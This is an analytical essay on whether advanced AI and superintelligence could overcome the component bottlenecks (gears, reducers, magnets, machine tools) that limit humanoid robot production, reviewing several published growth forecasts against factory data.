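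These problems also explain why Tesla isn't rushing to sell the robots. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customer shipments could start in 2027, and Musk now expects them around the end of that year. Before then, Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data. Parts of the design are still changing, so if a supplier buys tooling for today's hand, Tesla could need a different hand by the time the line reaches full speed.

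## Could advanced AI get round the component limits?

The estimate of 3 to 5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 assumes that people plan and run the expansion. Advanced AI could probably make the expansion two or three times as fast, mainly by getting more out of existing machines and designing robots that need fewer scarce parts. It would do much less to shorten the time needed to build new grinding machines or to show that a gear lasts.

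### AI directing human workers

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make a detailed case for very fast industrial growth. In the first stage, factories still rely on human manual labour. Workers wear phones or similar devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them work and advises each one in real time. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* work the same way. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because it needs no new robots.

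They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2× | People whose office jobs disappear take up manual work |

The product is 12, which the note rounds down to 10. A forum version, *The industrial explosion*, predicts this gain within a few years.

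The estimate looks far too high for strain wave gears, because machines limit a gear factory's output. Laifual's planned factory needs only about 200 production workers to make 800,000 gears a year, so doubling the workforce would add very little. Better workers would mostly reduce scrap. Raising the share of gears that pass inspection from 80 to 98 percent would give a line just over a fifth more usable gears. If better tool paths also cut machining time enough to add 30 percent, and the makers ran all their idle lines, adding 80 percent, output would rise about 2.8-fold. The resulting 7.6 million gears a year would be enough for about 630,000 of the example humanoids.

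Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by lowering the gain they assume from better-run firms, because AI would be slower to improve a firm's equipment than its organisation.

Using AI to direct workers could help more with planetary gearboxes, because car plants already have many suitable machines. If a third of the 90 million cars made each year have automatic transmissions with three planetary gear sets each, the car industry makes 90 million sets a year. Converting a quarter of that capacity would yield 22 million sets a year, enough for 11 million two-stage gearboxes. The main shortage is of people who know how to adapt the machines, so an AI that could guide thousands of machinists through the changeover at once would be very useful.

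### What AI has done in factories so far

Real factories report gains well short of tenfold. The World Economic Forum keeps a list of advanced factories and supply chains called the Global Lighthouse Network, which reached 238 sites in June 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Global Lighthouse Sites Demonstrate How AI Is Rewiring Manufacturing* (2026). McKinsey's *The continuing evolution of the Global Lighthouse Network* reports that one group of 12 new members raised labour productivity by 40 percent on average and shortened delivery times by 48 percent. Results at individual plants vary:

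| Plant | Rise in productivity | Cut in delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Singapore | 40% | |
| Lenovo, Monterrey | 58% | 85% |
| Siemens, Nanjing | 14% | 78% |

The first two results come from the World Economic Forum's *Smart, sustainable manufacturing* (2025) and the third from Railway News' *Siemens Nanjing Reports 14% Productivity Increase, 78% Lead Time Cut* (2026). The organisers pick sites for their good results, and some of the gains come from ordinary automation, so a typical factory would probably gain less. Delivery times also fell much more than output rose, which makes sense if software mostly removes the time parts spend waiting between machines.

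Most of the evidence on AI in precision machining is about preparation. Fortune (2025) reports that planning how to machine a part involves about 30 smaller problems, such as choosing tools and limiting vibration, and that the software company CloudNC trains small AI models to solve them one at a time. The machine-tool maker DMG MORI is also using AI to reduce programming work, according to Industriemagazin's *KI in der CNC-Fertigung*. *AI Agents On the Machine Shop Floor* (Panchal, 2026) describes faster quotes, scheduling and quality reports, though Panchal's company sells such software.

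These tools matter most when a factory switches products. A gear maker that cuts the same cup for months has to program the job only once.

Training may be a better sign of what AI-directed labour could do. Hadrian, an American maker of precision parts, says in *The Future of American Production* that its software trains factory technicians in 30 days or less. According to the policy group American Compass, Hadrian hired 45 technicians from 893 applicants in 2025, and its starting pay doesn't depend on experience. However, a company that accepts one applicant in 20 can choose fast learners, while a national programme would have to train almost everyone who applied.

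### Robots that build robots

In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the stock of robots and other machinery would initially take to double.

The first method compares what factories own with what they produce. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints billions, evidently a slip). If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in

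$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1\text{ years}$$

This ignores the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than offset this. They then assume that superhuman management would make the process two to four times faster, which brings the doubling time to about a year or less.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in

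$$\frac{100{,}000}{40{,}000 \times 3 \times 2} \approx 0.42\text{ years, or 5 months}$$

That is too fast for the whole industry, because companies would have to build new factories within weeks and recover the cost almost immediately. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI could halve the cost of building robots, which would bring the estimate back to about a year.

Both methods measure everything in dollars rather than counting scarce parts, so they treat $1 million of floor space as equal to $1 million of thread grinders, even when a factory has plenty of space and no grinders. According to the note, however, a type of equipment whose cost falls slowly could hold back growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a related Forethought paper, predicts that outside investors will invest so heavily in robot production that only "the rate at which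 robots can be built" would limit growth at first. The supply of gearboxes and grinding machines determines that rate.

A doubling time of one year would also be too slow to match *AI 2027*. Going from 200,000 robots a year to 12 million takes 5.9 doublings, or nearly six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the doubling time halving after one to five doublings. If it halves after three, the industry would reach 12 million a year after about four and a half years. They also point out that companies can grow faster at first by converting existing factories to make robots, so early growth depends mostly on how many machine tools they can take from other uses.

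Factories have started to use humanoids to help build humanoids, though only for simple work. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, which opened on September 12, 2026, can make 10,000 robots a year and finishes one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Its humanoids stack, load and carry materials, while other robots and lifting aids help with final assembly, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026). At that rate, the line would need only about 1,700 hours to make 10,000 robots, so it could make four or five times as many a year by running around the clock, if it had the parts.

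Making precision parts without people is harder. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a 50 kg metal box, about a metre on each side, that would use the robot arms and machine tools inside it to make copies of itself. A commenter on the essay had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. The company's machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but it still needed people. More capable robots could plausibly take over the remaining work. That would free skilled machinists and keep machines running at night, but a gear line that already runs around the clock would gain little.

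### Machines that need fewer scarce parts

A robot doesn't need legs to work on a flat factory floor. China Daily's *AI integration fuels manufacturing upgrade* (2026) reported that a wheeled humanoid picked items from tightly stacked bins without human help at a Shanghai exhibition in October 2026. Replacing the legs with wheels might save about ten of the example robot's 22 reducers.

Four-legged robots also need fewer reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that current planetary gearbox production could supply 750,000 four-legged robots a year, and their figures imply 12 reducers per robot. The table shows how many machines of each kind the world could build if reducers were interchangeable and annual reducer production were 7.7 million, the lower of the earlier estimates.

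| Machine | Reducers each | Machines a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example humanoid | 22 | 350,000 | |
| Two arms on wheels | About 12 | 640,000 | Can't use ladders or cross rough ground |
| Four-legged robot | 12 | 640,000 | Has no hands |
| Fixed arm with six joints | 6 | 1.3 million | Can't go to the work |

The same supply of components can therefore build two to four times as many robots if they are simpler machines. Industry also has more practice at making these. Factories built about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, five times the number of humanoids. Denain and Rivière's central estimate is that, after a demand shock, production would reach 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. *AI 2027* counts all such machines towards its million robots a month.

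Specialised machines could save even more reducers. In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that humanoids are a poor choice for mass production. If a product needs 1,000 motions, a factory can chain 1,000 simple devices that each make one. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much as humanoids would for the same money. Drexler thinks AI matters most for designing these machines, because designing and making many specialised parts is now the expensive step.

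Many such devices can use cams or air cylinders instead of precision gears. But they replace manual work, so they would speed up the assembly of a strain wave gear much more than the cutting of its teeth. They also work best when the product stays the same, but robot designs change every year or two.

Drexler cites a Chinese company's claim that AI-assisted engineering cut the price of its chess-playing arm from about $40,000 to $1,000. A chess arm has to lift only a few grams, so this is weak evidence about a humanoid's hips and knees, but it suggests that designers can avoid expensive parts when a job doesn't need them.

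Another option is to build robots that wear out quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested that robots could still be useful if they lasted only a year, stayed plugged in much of the time and did some tasks at half speed. This saves less on strain wave gears than it might seem, because Laifual's gears already last only a little over a year when run around the clock. Robots that worked one shift a day could use cheap pressed gears, but the same work would take three times as many robots.

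Shorter-lived robots also increase the production needed later. A fleet of 10 million robots needs 3.3 million replacements a year if each robot lasts three years, and 10 million if each lasts one. Nearly all of that extra demand comes after the first year, so quickly made, short-lived robots could still be useful in a short, rapid build-up.

### How much faster could a superintelligence go?

Todd guesses at a 2- to 10-fold speed-up because he expects that AI would help manage factory construction and that the first robots could work on new factories day and night.

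At the growth rate behind the estimate of 3 to 5 million humanoids in 2030, production would take about four years to reach 12 million a year. Reaching that level in one year would require a fourfold speed-up, which is well within Todd's range, but even the slowest part of the supply chain would have to speed up that much.

Kokotajlo expects more. He thinks a superintelligence could learn from decades of records at companies such as Tesla and Ford, so it would need much less practical experience than people do. It might design a slightly better robot and a plan for converting factories within a week. Six months of work would then bring production to a million robots a year.

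A million robots a year within six months looks difficult but possible if most of them are simple. A million two-armed robots on wheels would need 12 million reducers. The world makes about 7.7 million by the lower estimate, and strain wave gear makers could add 2.2 million on idle lines. Converted car-gear lines could supply the remaining 2 million, but other industries would then get no reducers.

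Kokotajlo next argues that bottlenecks can't be as rigid as they look, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, a rival rocket company. He adds that a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is ahead of his competitors. The comparison does show that good management matters a great deal. But Musk also runs Tesla, whose production of Optimus is late partly because of problems with hands, gears and suppliers.

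Kokotajlo thinks nobody can rule out radical inventions such as self-copying molecular-scale machines. These would make gearboxes irrelevant and any forecast based on present-day parts useless. There is no good way to estimate how likely they are to appear within a year.

He also thought that robots and cars need similar tolerances. That is roughly right for motors and simple planetary gearboxes, but much less so for a strain wave gear's thin cup, which machinists must finish to within 0.005 mm.

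### Which steps would still take time?

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses a robot factory to explain the limits of adding more intelligence. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times. An accurate simulation would let them test many changes at once. Trammell accepts that better tools could eventually make the process much faster, but someone has to develop those tools first.

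The same applies to a new line for strain wave gears. In the earlier example, the line took 18 months to produce its first qualified gears. The third column below is a guess at what excellent planning could achieve.

| Step | Ordinary time | With excellent planning | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a building | 12 months | 3 months | Converting an existing building |
| Get the machines | During construction | 6 months, alongside the building | Capacity of machine-tool makers |
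| Install the machines | 1 month | 2 weeks | Alignment and test cuts |
| Run trial batches | 2 months | 1 month | Repeated cutting, hardening and measuring |
| Qualify the gears | 3 months | 2 months | Endurance tests |
| **Total** | **18 months** | **9.5 months** | |

Planning thus makes the process about twice as fast. If the company could take suitable machines from other factories within three months, the total would fall to 6.5 months, nearly three times as fast.

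Getting new machines is the hardest step to shorten because machine-tool makers need precision machines, castings and bearings of their own. They are also already busy, with American machine-tool orders in July 2026 more than 50 percent above a year earlier (Brooks, 2026, *US Machine Tool Orders Still Rising*). If a grinder maker took six months to expand and another three to build the new machines, a gear maker that ordered in January would receive them in October. AI could help by simplifying the machines, training fitters and deciding which customers should wait.

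Endurance tests are easier to speed up. A strain wave gear contains a ball bearing, and the life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of the load:

$$L_2 = L_1\left(\frac{P_1}{P_2}\right)^3$$

Here $L_1$ is the bearing's life at load $P_1$, and $L_2$ is its life at load $P_2$. Doubling the load shortens a 10,000-hour test to 1,250 hours, or 52 days. The risk is that the extra load breaks the gear in a way that normal use wouldn't, for example by cracking the cup. Testing 100 gears together gives more reliable results but doesn't shorten the test. In an emergency, a company could start production before the test ended and replace the gears if they failed.

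A factory can harden more steel by adding furnaces, even though each batch takes hours and AI can't make heat move through metal faster. The fixed time delays only the first batch. The same applies to calibration and trial runs, which a reader of Todd's essay warned would take a long time for every robot. UBTECH tests each finished robot for more than four hours and still completes one every ten minutes, so it must be testing at least 24 at once.

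AI could also speed up some parts of magnet production more than others. It could choose a better powder size, spot a badly adjusted furnace and raise a new factory's pass rate from 75 percent to 90 percent, which would yield a fifth more usable magnets. It might also shorten the gap between a factory's first magnets and its first sales, which was a year at MP Materials. It could do less about the days or weeks a separation line takes to settle. In grain-boundary diffusion, the distance dysprosium travels grows only with the square root of time, so going twice as deep takes four times as long, though designers could shorten this step by using thinner magnets. Faster factory work wouldn't help a buyer who is waiting for a Chinese export licence.

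Building a supplier network is a further obstacle, since a new region may need hundreds of firms that make castings, bearings and tools. AI could find suppliers and draw up contracts quickly, and a central planner could guarantee orders so that the firms all started at once, but they would still need machines. China has an advantage because, as Denain and Rivière observe, its suppliers, assemblers and customers are already in the same industrial clusters.

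### Would it take 10 to 20 years?

Some people expect a much slower expansion even with very capable AI. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in *Asterisk* magazine about when AI systems could run mines, factories and power plants with no human labour. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

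Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He points to small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years ago but still aren't common. He also thinks repair matters as much as production, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Factories depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

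Cotra replies that humanoids already exist and that their main limitation is software. Once the software is good enough, AI could use the robots factories already make, and production could keep doubling as solar panel production has. She expects companies to train AI on unwritten factory skills because automating them would be profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error.

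Lee's lower figure is close to what steady growth would give without much help from AI. If the world made 200,000 humanoids in 2027 and doubled output every year, it would have built 100 million by the end of 2035. The delivery-robot example is weaker evidence, because those robots earned thin profits and were never in as much demand as a general-purpose worker would be. His argument about repair is stronger, because fixing robots that often break down takes the same scarce gears and motors as building new ones.

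Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps on machines redesigned with bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. By that measure, the growth in 2026 is evidence against his view, although most buyers still don't want the robots for manual work.
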